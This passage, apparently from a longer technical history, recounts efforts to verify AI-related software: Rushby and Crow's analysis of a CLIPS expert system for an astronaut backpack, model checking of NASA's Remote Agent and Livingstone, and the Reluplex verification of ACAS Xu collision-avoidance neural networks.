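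Salience can cause a similar problem. Suppose the fourth rule replaces C with D whether or not E is present, and a new rule with higher salience replaces C and E together with F. If the program starts from A alone, it still always ends with D. If it starts from A and E, it ends with D and E if it goes through B, but with F if it goes through C. These examples disproved a conjecture by Rushby and Whitehurst.

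Rushby and Crow thought a practical test would probably require programmers to give up both negative conditions and conflict resolution, which few would accept. Trying every possible input might reveal such cases but would take a lot of computing. They suggested instead analysing the whole program, using the fact that only a limited set of facts can ever appear in its working memory.

### Why the proof failed

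Rushby and Crow tried to verify informally that the backpack program carried out its recovery procedure in the right order. They thought this would be fairly straightforward for a program whose rules recorded each stage explicitly. For example, if the program was testing side B and side B passed, a rule could remove the fact "stage 3" and add "stage 7". Lawler and Williams had instead represented each stage by a combination of other facts, and some of those combinations served two purposes.

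The rule described earlier leaves "side B suspect", "side A off" and "side B on" in working memory, with no "electronics fault". That combination is supposed to mean that side B has passed its test in backup mode, and it makes the rules for a good side B applicable. But the program has not run the test yet. The same facts help to trigger 12 test rules, each of which matches wrong thruster signals for a particular command. If one of these rules fires, it adds "electronics fault" again, which blocks the rules for a good side B. If the signals are correct, no test rule matches, and the program treats side B as good.

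If side B is faulty, a test rule and a rule for a good side B are applicable at the same time. The test rule has to fire first, but nothing in the program ensured that it would. It did because the test rules came earlier in the file, and this implementation of CLIPS usually fired earlier rules first when nothing else determined the order.

Rushby and Crow discovered this because they could not understand why the program worked. After studying all the rules, they still could not explain how it managed to detect a fault in the suspect side. They then ran experiments in which they changed the order of the rules. In one of these, side A was faulty in both modes and the command was a negative pitch rotation:

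| Order of the rules in the file | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Test rules before recovery rules | Suspected side A, tested it and found it bad |
| Recovery rules before test rules | Suspected side A, never tested it and declared it good |

CLIPS's documentation warned programmers not to rely on any particular order in such cases. A new version of CLIPS, or a programmer tidying the file, could therefore have changed the program's diagnosis without changing any of its rules.

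Weak verification could not have succeeded, because a weak proof must cover the case in which the rule for a good side B fires first, and the program gives the wrong answer in that case. Rushby and Crow said that approximate semantics could not analyze the program's dependence on rule order. This is a limitation if the aim is to prove that the program works on one particular version of CLIPS. But the developers were entitled to rely only on what the documentation guaranteed, and by that standard the program was incorrect. To make a weak proof possible, they would have had to remove the hidden dependence, either by using salience or by recording each stage explicitly.

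*Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes Lockheed's check of the same expert system. Lockheed's translation left out the procedural side of the rules, so the check was unlikely to reveal that their order mattered.

### Other errors in the program

Rushby and Crow looked for further errors by reading the code, running a checking tool that came with CLIPS, and testing the program. For the tests, they divided the possible inputs into 11 groups that the program should handle in different ways, then ran thousands of automatically generated cases. The program misbehaved in four of the 11 groups. The main errors they found by all these methods, apart from the dependence on rule order, were these:

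- If there was no command, the program entered an infinite loop. It could not report a thruster that was firing when every thruster should have been off.
- If there was more than one command, the program tested nothing and reported that the backpack was operating correctly.
- If the suspect side passed its test in backup mode, the program could report a "coupled" failure before it had tested the other side.
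- Four gyro rules required the automatic attitude hold to be off, while all the other gyro rules required it to be on.
- One fuel rule did not check that there had been no other failure, although the program assumed that only one thing would fail at a time.
- The same fuel rule added the fact "checking thruster" instead of "checking thrusters", the wording used elsewhere.

The error with multiple commands is probably the most dangerous, because it gives false reassurance. In one test, the input contained a rotation command and a downward movement command, and only one of the two required thrusters on side A was on. The program fired five rules, printed that sides A and B were on, and finished. The input also had an implausible combination of gyro and attitude-hold settings, but Rushby and Crow pointed out that malfunctions can produce such inputs.

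This error is related to the problem with rule order. The program has rules that recognise wrong thruster signals but none that confirm correct ones, so it treats a side as good whenever no test rule fires. When there are two commands, no test rule can match, so the program reports success without checking anything. A test in a conventional program normally has an explicit branch for each outcome, so a reader can see whether the program ran the test and what it will do next.

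A proof that the program met Rushby and Crow's detailed specification would not have revealed the error, because they had derived parts of that specification from the program's behaviour. These parts included an exception for multiple commands, under which the program declares the side good without examining its outputs. A program could therefore satisfy the specification and still miss a broken thruster whenever the astronaut turned and moved at the same time. Rushby and Crow listed this behaviour as an error, but someone who read only the proof would have had no reason to suspect it.

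### The same program in BASIC

Rushby and Crow suspected that the expert system was really an ordinary step-by-step procedure, so they rewrote it in BASIC. They chose BASIC because its limited facilities made it the closest conventional match to CLIPS. Their version left out the tank tests and took about 100 lines. The corresponding 97 CLIPS rules took 1,467 lines, not counting comments and blank lines.

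Most of the difference came from the thruster tables. The CLIPS program had 72 nearly identical rules, each comparing one command with one set of thruster signals. CLIPS had no subroutines that could do the same comparison with different values, so the developers wrote it out again for each case. This repetition made mistakes easy to make, as the four inconsistent gyro rules show. If NASA had changed the thruster assignments, somebody would have had to edit many of the rules by hand.

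The BASIC program rejected multiple commands with an error message instead of reporting that all was well. Working on it also helped Rushby and Crow realise how restrictively the original program treated multiple commands.

The comparison is not entirely fair to CLIPS. Rushby and Crow wrote their version after studying the original closely, and a second attempt is often shorter and clearer than the first. They intended it only as a proof of concept and had not checked its behaviour for every command. The CLIPS total also includes rules for printing and demonstrations. The developers did not have to write 72 rules to use CLIPS. They could have stored the thruster table as facts in working memory and written a few general rules with variables to compare it with the signals. Lawler and Williams said they had designed their rules for speed, and Rushby and Crow agreed that the program should run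 reasonably fast.

### Whether the language was to blame

Rushby and Crow thought the most important result of their work was the doubt it cast on using languages like CLIPS to handle faults. A capable system for the real backpack would have needed far more functions than the prototype. They did not believe any known technique could assure the reliability of a CLIPS program that complex, and they advised NASA to re-examine any rule-based programs it intended for critical uses. They thought a conventional program might offer greater assurance for tasks that did not need a rule language.

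Rushby and Crow also attacked the common claim that rule languages are declarative, meaning that people can understand the rules without knowing how the computer will run them. Joseph Giarratano and Gary Riley made this claim in a textbook on CLIPS. Christine Chee and Margaret Power went further in a 1990 conference paper, saying that programmers could change a knowledge base without worrying about the order of execution. Rushby and Crow called the idea "a dangerous delusion" because programmers who believed it might not notice that their program depended on the order in which its rules fired.

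The backpack program is a clear counterexample to the general claim that rule languages are declarative, but it does not show that every rule program depends on the order in which its rules fire. Weak verification can establish that some properties of a particular program hold for any firing order. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular program is declarative, and in which respects, than whether its language is.

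Rushby and Crow gave several reasons for caution about the rest of their verdict. The program was only a demonstration prototype, so its errors were not surprising. Its task was mostly a fixed sequence of steps, which suits a conventional language better than a set of independent rules. They also did not consider it AI in any meaningful sense. Expert systems typically use rules of thumb to search through many possible solutions, whereas this program looked up answers in a table and followed a fixed procedure.

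Rushby had earlier proposed minimum competency requirements for programs whose full behaviour nobody could specify. The backpack program was simple enough to specify completely, so the study did not test whether such requirements would work for a program that really depended on expert judgement.

However, the program may have been more typical than these caveats suggest. Rushby and Crow noted that most examples in the CLIPS textbook were similar, and they thought other NASA "expert systems" might be too. If so, people often used rule languages for tasks that did not need them, and the same errors could easily have occurred in other programs.

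Other researchers, including Culbert and colleagues, put more emphasis on how people used the language. In a later paper, *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton attributed the reliability of knowledge-based systems directly to disciplined programming and testing. The backpack study offers some support for this view. A programmer working in CLIPS could have prevented several of the errors by using explicit stages, checking for multiple commands and reviewing the file for misspelled facts.

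But the language made the most serious hidden error hard to notice. Lawler and Williams apparently believed that earlier rules fire first, and every run of their program was consistent with this. Rushby and Crow thought the mistake was reasonable. They compared CLIPS with conventional languages that do not specify the order in which a program evaluates the inputs to a function. Programmers can remember that this order is undefined, but in CLIPS the order of rule firing was fixed in some cases and undefined in others, which is harder to remember. The prototype already used eight levels of salience and would have needed more to control the order properly.

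Ordinary testing could not expose the mistake either, because this implementation of CLIPS made the same choice between tied rules every time. Rushby and Crow recommended adding a test mode that would put tied rules in random order, as later versions of CLIPS can. A developer who ran the backpack program many times in that mode would probably have seen it declare a faulty side good.

Rushby and Crow still thought AI could help with diagnosis in space, but expected the useful methods to reason from a model of the equipment instead of a list of rules. Spacecraft engineers were slow to adopt such methods. *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* examines experience with Livingstone, a model-based diagnosis program, and reports that no spacecraft project went on to use it in operations.

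## Model checking the Remote Agent spacecraft software

Livingstone flew once, in a May 1999 experiment, as one of the three main programs in Remote Agent, AI software that took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of Remote Agent by model checking, in which a program automatically explores all the states of a finite model to find any that violate a given property. They found several errors in how its tasks interacted. An error of the same kind, in a different part of the code, later stopped Remote Agent in flight.

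### How Remote Agent worked

Controllers normally operate a spacecraft by sending it long lists of timed commands, but Remote Agent accepted goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the flight's only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. It started with an incomplete plan and added whatever its model of the spacecraft required. For example, the probe had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit, so it had to point its camera at them, which might mean turning first. If the planner reached a dead end, it went back and tried a different choice.

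The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran several tasks at once, and monitored the conditions they depended on, such as the camera being on. Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings to infer the equipment's state. If the readings did not fit the commands, it searched for the most likely set of failures that would explain them and suggested a repair. If no repair worked, the executive requested a new plan from the planner.

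Bernard and colleagues contrasted this design with expert systems, whose programmers decide what the result should be and write rules to produce it. Remote Agent's programs instead reasoned from general descriptions of the spacecraft, so engineers could reuse the programs on another mission by replacing the descriptions.

Software that composes its own command sequences is hard to test, because nobody knows in advance which sequences it will produce. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report that they could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. They ran most of their tests on simpler simulators, using variations on the scenarios they expected in flight.

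### Reducing the executive to a finite model

In April and May 1997 Klaus Havelund, Mike Lowry and John Penix analysed the core of the executive with the SPIN model checker. They published the study in 2001 as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*.

The executive was a good candidate for model checking because it ran many tasks at once. A scheduler switches the processor between tasks, so their steps can mix in many orders. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. Each test run covers only one order, and the tester usually does not control which.

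When two orders of steps lead to the same state, a model checker explores that state only once, because whatever can happen next is the same for both. Two ten-step tasks have just 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and three have 1,331. But a state also includes the value of every variable, and each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on model checking. People usually deal with it by abstraction, which means leaving details out of the model.

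Havelund and colleagues focused on how the executive prevented tasks from interfering with one another. Two tasks could not run at the same time if one needed the camera on and the other needed it off, so each task had to lock the conditions it needed in a shared table. A background process, the daemon, compared this table with a separate database of the conditions that actually held on the spacecraft. If a locked condition failed, for instance because the camera lost power, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

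The model kept little beyond the operations on the lock table and included only a few tasks and conditions. It condensed about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code into 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language.

### Properties, search and counterexamples

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the two properties that the group checked:

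- Release property: a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- Abort property: if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it.

The release property is a safety property. The group expressed it by adding a statement at the end of each task that all its locks were free, which SPIN tested whenever a run reached that point. The abort property is a liveness property, and they wrote it in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

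□(condition broken → ◇ tasks informed).

The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". In the model, "informed" meant that the tasks had actually ended.

To check a formula like this, SPIN first negates it and converts the result into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly those runs that break the property. It then runs the automaton in step with the model. From the starting state it follows one possible step after another, and when it reaches a state it has already explored, it goes back and tries a step it has not taken. If it finds a run that the automaton accepts, it prints the run as a counterexample. If it has tried every step it can reach without finding one, the property is true of the model. When steps cannot affect each other, SPIN saves time by not trying them in every order.

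SPIN can refute even a liveness property, because any endless run of a finite model must revisit a state. A counterexample to the abort property is a finite path leading either to a loop in which the tasks are never notified of the failure or to a state where nothing more can happen.

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds per search.

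### The errors found in 1997

The group found five errors. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and one was a harmless inefficiency that made the program execute some code twice. The first four arose because tasks interleaved in ways the programmers had not expected.

The error in releasing locks was particularly easy to miss. The programmers had made sure a task would release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the release itself. If a condition failed just as a task was about to release its lock, the daemon could interrupt the task, and the lock would stay in the table after the task ended.

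One violation of the abort property involved how the daemon decided when to sleep. Each kind of event had a counter that went up whenever such an event occurred. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked whether the counters had changed since it last looked. SPIN found a run in which this precaution failed. The daemon examines the lock table, finds nothing wrong, sees no change in the counters and decides to sleep. Before it does so, a condition fails and a counter goes up. The daemon goes to sleep without noticing, and will not find the failure unless a later event wakes it.

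Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, which is code that the scheduler may not interrupt. The failure could then occur only before the check, which would detect it, or after the daemon was asleep, when it would wake the daemon.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. The Remote Agent programmers said the work had found errors they probably would have missed otherwise and had identified a major design flaw.

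These results are strong evidence that model checking can find bugs, but they do not prove that the rest of the executive was correct. The group made most of its simplifications informally and never proved that an error in the Lisp program would also appear in the model. The group could confirm each error by comparing SPIN's trace with the Lisp code, and all five were real. If SPIN had found no errors, the Lisp program might still have contained one in a detail the group had left out, or one that occurred only with more tasks than the model included.

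### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday 17 May 1999. Its team had prepared a 12-hour trial and a six-day one, but compressed them into a two-day experiment because of the demands of the main mission. Ground controllers or the probe's other software could disable Remote Agent with a single command.

Remote Agent made a plan, made a new one after a simulated fault in the camera's power switch, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that it had not turned the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped making progress, though the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

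By late that afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock in which two threads of the executive (sequences of steps that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One thread, A, waits for signal 1 and then sends signal 2, while the other, B, waits for signal 2 and then sends signal 1. Each thread counts the signals it has received and, before waiting, compares that count with the total number sent. Suppose B has sent signal 1 five times, A has dealt with all five, and B is about to send a sixth.

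1. A compares its own count for signal 1 with the total. Both are five, so A decides to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, the scheduler switches to B.
3. B sends signal 1, and the total rises to six. A is not waiting yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. B finds no new signal 2 and starts waiting for one.
5. The scheduler switches back to A, which continues from where it stopped. It does not compare the counts again, and starts waiting for signal 1.
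6. A will not send signal 2 until it receives signal 1, and B will not send signal 1 until it receives signal 2. Neither thread can continue.

This is the same error as the daemon's, in which another process can interrupt between a check and a wait. The result was worse here because the other process was waiting for a reply, so no later event could wake A. Placing steps 1 and 5 in a critical section would have prevented the deadlock. If B had sent its signal before the check, A would have seen a total of six and continued. A signal sent afterwards would have woken A, which would already have been waiting.

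The deadlock had never occurred in ground testing, despite thousands of opportunities. More testing of the same kind might not have helped much, because scheduling depends on details such as what else the computer is running, and those details differed in flight.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the discovery in 1997 had not prevented the failure. Their study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, so they had neither the resources nor the assignment to check the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended, so even a complete proof of the 1997 code would not have covered the thread that failed, as De Millo and colleagues might have predicted.

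The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. They thought it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday the team ran a new six-hour experiment with the faulty code still in place, and met the remaining objectives.

### A weekend of analysis

That same Friday, the Ames group obtained the executive's source code to test whether model checking could have found the error. They knew the failure involved communication between a planning process and an executive process, but not where the error was. One team read the code and selected about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to a second team without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second team had built a model, and the model checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

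The speed is impressive, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the 1997 study. The analysts knew that something had gone wrong, whereas in 1997 nobody had told the group there was an error to find. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from two years earlier, so people had narrowed the search to a small piece of code before the model checker confirmed their suspicion.

For the second analysis, the group again rewrote the Lisp by hand, this time as a Java model, and used Java PathFinder, which it had developed after the 1997 study, to translate the model into PROMELA. The signal counters could grow forever, giving the program an infinite number of states, so at first the group made each counter go back to zero after two. This was another informal simplification, since a task that missed exactly three signals would see no change in the counter.

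They later used an abstraction tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "A's count equals the total". If this statement is true when B sends a signal, it becomes false. If it was already false, the tool may be unable to determine whether it stays false, so the model checker tries both possibilities. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and perhaps more, which was not guaranteed for the 1997 model. If the simplified program never violates a safety property, neither does the original Java program, though some reported errors may be false alarms.

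Researchers have continued to reduce the work of building models. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) mentions a later version of Java PathFinder that checks compiled Java programs directly. Size remains a concern, however, and Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center studied how well model checking scales for spacecraft. They noted that engineers increasingly use such methods on spacecraft.

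### Checking Livingstone's models

The executive was a conventional concurrent program in most respects. Livingstone was closer to what people usually mean by AI, and it consisted of a general reasoning engine and a separate model of the particular spacecraft. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons developed a way to check the spacecraft model.

Livingstone's models are declarative, meaning that they describe the equipment without giving instructions for diagnosing it. In Pecheur and Simmons's example, a valve has two normal modes, open and closed, and two failure modes, stuck open and stuck closed. Its flow can be off, low, nominal or high, and its command can be open, close or none. The model includes these two statements:

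- If the valve is closed, the flow is off.
- If the valve is closed and receives the command to open, its next mode is open or one of the failure modes.

Suppose Livingstone's engine detects a command to open the valve, but the flow reading stays off. If the model specifies that an open valve has some flow, the reading rules out "open" but not "stuck closed", so the engine can diagnose a stuck valve.

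One valve has up to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of mode, flow and command, so 30 separate valves have about 10⁵⁰. SPIN could never finish checking these because it examines states one at a time. Pecheur and Simmons therefore used SMV, a symbolic model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, which represents sets of states as logical conditions. For example, the condition "valve 1 is closed" covers every such state, whatever the other 29 valves are doing. SMV starts with a condition for the initial states and combines it with the rules for how the system can change to get a condition for all the states one step away. It repeats this until no new states appear.

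Translating a program for a model checker by hand often took weeks or months. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a translator that converted a Livingstone model and the properties to check into SMV's language, and converted any counterexample back. Engineers could therefore use the checker without learning SMV. The translation was feasible partly because both languages describe components that have a limited number of values and all change together at each step.

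One property they might check is that, unless something has broken, a high flow through valve 1 is always possible:

AG(not broken → EF(flow = high)).

AG means "in every state that the system can reach", and EF means "some sequence of steps leads to a state where". The property holds if high flow remains possible whenever everything works, even if the flow is never high.

Other useful checks resembled those Suwa and colleagues had run on ONCOCIN's rules. Suppose a designer writes that a closed valve opens when it receives a command and stays closed when the pressure is low. If both conditions hold, the model requires the valve to be both open and closed at the next step. If neither holds, the model leaves the valve's next state undefined. The translator could generate properties requiring that exactly one such condition always holds, and SMV then searched for violations.

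In the Deep Space 1 model, which was several thousand lines long, these checks found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center also used the translator on a system for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. Their model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV could process it in less than a minute. The model was easier to search than might be expected from its size because valves, tanks and sensors can change or fail at almost any time and in almost any order, so every state was at most three steps from the start.

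### The model and the engine

None of these checks covered Livingstone's reasoning engine. Pecheur (2001) summed up the approach as "the model is the program". The engine stayed the same from one application to another, so its designers could verify it separately, and users could trust it as C programmers trust a compiler. Yang and colleagues' tests later found bugs in C compilers, which makes the comparison less reassuring, though most programmers do rely on compilers successfully.

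Including the engine would have made the search far harder because Livingstone keeps a history of what the spacecraft might have been doing. If the propellant plant has about 10⁵⁵ possible states, as Pecheur later calculated, there are about 10⁵⁵ⁿ possible histories of n steps.

A proof about the model therefore cannot show that Livingstone will make the right diagnosis, but it can sometimes show that no program could make it from the available readings. For example, a closed valve and one that is stuck closed produce the same flow until someone tries to open them. If two conditions in the model give the same readings whatever commands the executive sends, better reasoning cannot tell them apart, and the engineers need another sensor.

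To examine the engine itself, Pecheur and Simmons turned to controlled runs of the real Livingstone program with a simulated spacecraft. *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, by Lindsey and Pecheur, describes the tool that followed. This method tests the actual code, but only in the situations that the simulation produces.

The flight gave some direct evidence that the diagnoses were good. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that Remote Agent correctly distinguished a failed device from a failed sensor, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared stuck off. But these were a few simulated faults the team had chosen in advance. During Friday's run, a real fault elsewhere in the software lost a message about the ion engine, which left Remote Agent with a wrong but harmless estimate of the engine's state. The team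 had known that lost messages could cause such errors but had decided preventing them was outside the scope of the experiment. A check of Livingstone's model would not have revealed this problem, because the model described the spacecraft and not message delivery.

### The planner

Model checking found errors that mattered. The one failure that stopped Remote Agent came from ordinary supporting code, and a freeze makes an AI system useless however well it reasons. But neither property checked with SPIN concerned whether a plan was sensible, and the Livingstone checks covered the AI's knowledge but not the conclusions it drew.

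The planner made most of the decisions and caused the most trouble during development. Of the 580 problem reports the team filed between April 1997 and April 1999, 233 concerned the planner, compared with 100 for the executive and 85 for Livingstone. In the last few months before the flight, testers kept finding cases where the planner worked as designed but could not produce a plan in the time allowed. The formal tests had assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Those tests covered every pair of values for the planner's settings, but one failure depended on a particular combination of three values.

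The planner might have to make a new plan at any of 172,800 moments in the two-day experiment, too many for the team to test. They used their knowledge of the planner's model to find 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around those times, which revealed two more bugs. The team estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if it did. To guard against harmful commands, spacecraft engineers reviewed what Remote Agent did in the expected scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the spacecraft's operating rules. The program was similar to the separate checker that Rushby had considered for aircraft loading plans, except that the team applied it to test runs on the ground.

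## Proving properties of a collision-avoidance neural network

Engineers could read the spacecraft model that Remote Agent's planner used, but a neural network contains no such readable model. A small network is still mathematically simple enough for a computer to prove things about it. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

Large commercial aircraft must already carry an older collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration began developing a successor called ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various outcomes with given probabilities. Rather than writing rules, they had a computer score every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a lookup table. According to *Guaranteeing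 Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), NASA's Ikhana drone has flown demonstrations of the system.

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks trained to approximate the table's scores. In simulations the networks performed as well as the table, and dividing the work among several small networks made them about as fast. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to verify an early prototype of this kind, which needed less than 3 megabytes.

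The system chooses an advisory from seven pieces of information:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also measured from the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

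The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values). Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 trained parameters, so all 45 have about 600,000.

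### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Property 8 applies when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. If the intruder is behind the drone and flying in roughly the same direction, the network should either continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". As constraints on one network's inputs and outputs, they look like this (angles are in radians):

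| | Property 3 (head-on) | Property 8 (weak left) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to −0.75π |
| Relative heading ψ | At least 3.10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Drone's speed | At least 980 ft/s | 600 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 ft/s | 600 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score |

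Both are partial specifications, like Rushby's minimum competency requirements. The inputs can take any value in the stated ranges, so no finite number of tests can cover them all.

### From a network to linear constraints

A verifier proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. For the head-on property, a counterexample is an input within the stated ranges for which the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which adds four inequalities to the constraints. The property holds if no input satisfies all the constraints.

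Most of the network is easy to express in this form. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, and that sum is a linear equation. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, which turns the sum z into a = max(0, z). No single linear equation describes it, but a choice between two sets of linear constraints does:

- The ReLU is active: z ≥ 0 and a = z.
- The ReLU is inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0.

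Fixing every ReLU as either active or inactive leaves only linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently, but 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one individually.

One cheap way to do this is to compute interval bounds, which give the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

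h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and its output is h₁ + h₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2.

The output can never actually reach 2, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive. Interval bounds do not record this, but the verifier can recover it by splitting the problem into two cases:

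- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0. The output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁. The output is x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the output is at most 1. The network's two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states, but the verifier needed only two cases because fixing the state of one ReLU also determined the state of the other. Verifying a larger network depends heavily on ruling out combinations in this way.

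### Why the problem is hard

Probably no method can quickly verify properties of this kind for every ReLU network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a network has a counterexample to such a property is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem that limited the rule checkers. They built a network that imitates a logical formula, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for all formulas.

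Take a formula made of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not R" as 1 − R. It computes the whole clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (P + Q + (1 − R))).

If at least one of the three parts is true, their sum is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0, and the clause gets the value 1. If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets 0. The network then adds the clause values. For a formula with n clauses, the total can reach n exactly when some choice of inputs satisfies every clause. The property "the total is always below n" therefore holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied.

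This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can also take values in between. If every input is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause gets the value 1 and even a contradictory formula appears to be satisfied. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to force every input close to 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that those units accept every value from 0 to 1, including ½.

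Their repair uses the same pair of ReLUs as the worked example, with x₂ fixed at ½. The sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) is the distance between x and ½. If the specification requires this distance to be exactly ½, x can only be 0 or 1, and the rest of the argument still holds.

NP-completeness also requires a short piece of evidence that a computer can use to confirm quickly that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample itself, but did not show that its digits would always be short enough to write out. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of the active ReLUs, which reduces the check to solving a set of linear constraints. They also proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

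The mistakes did not affect the verifier, because they were in a theorem about how hard its task is. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Its proof uses networks that encode logical puzzles, and a network trained to steer a drone may be much easier to analyse.

### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues named their algorithm Reluplex because it adds ReLUs to the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex starts with a trial value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges, and the method repairs these one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while. It works as follows:

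1. Start with trial values that satisfy all the linear equations.
2. If a variable is outside its range, move it back and adjust other variables to keep the equations true. If no adjustment is possible, this case contains no counterexample.
3. If every variable is in range but some ReLU's output does not match its input, change one of the two so that they match. This may push another variable out of range, in which case return to step 2.
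4. If the same ReLU has needed repair five times, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.
5. Stop when all the ranges and ReLUs agree, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has failed, which proves the property.

Suppose Reluplex is checking whether the small example network can output 0.5 or more. Here z₁ stands for x₁ − x₂ and z₂ for x₂ − x₁. All the variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output must equal h₁ + h₂, so it raises h₁ to 0.5 as well. Now h₁ no longer matches z₁, which is still 0, so it raises z₁ to 0.5. With x₂ still at 0, that requires x₁ to be 0.5, which makes z₂ equal to −0.5. The second ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, and h₂ is already 0, so all the constraints hold. Reluplex has found the input (0.5, 0) without splitting.

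When no solution exists, much of the work is tightening the variables' ranges. Suppose the question is whether the output can be 1.1 or more. Since h₁ is at most 1, h₂ would have to be at least 0.1. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so z₂ is at least 0.1 too. But z₁ = −z₂, so z₁ is negative and h₁ must be 0. The output then equals h₂, which is at most 1, so it cannot reach 1.1. This settles the question without a split, although interval bounds alone could not settle it.

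Katz and colleagues found tightening extremely useful on the real networks. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often work out the states of all the others. It also kept track of which split had caused each contradiction, so if the fifth of eight nested splits had caused one, it could abandon the last three at once.

Reluplex and five existing solvers were tested on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the existing solvers answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

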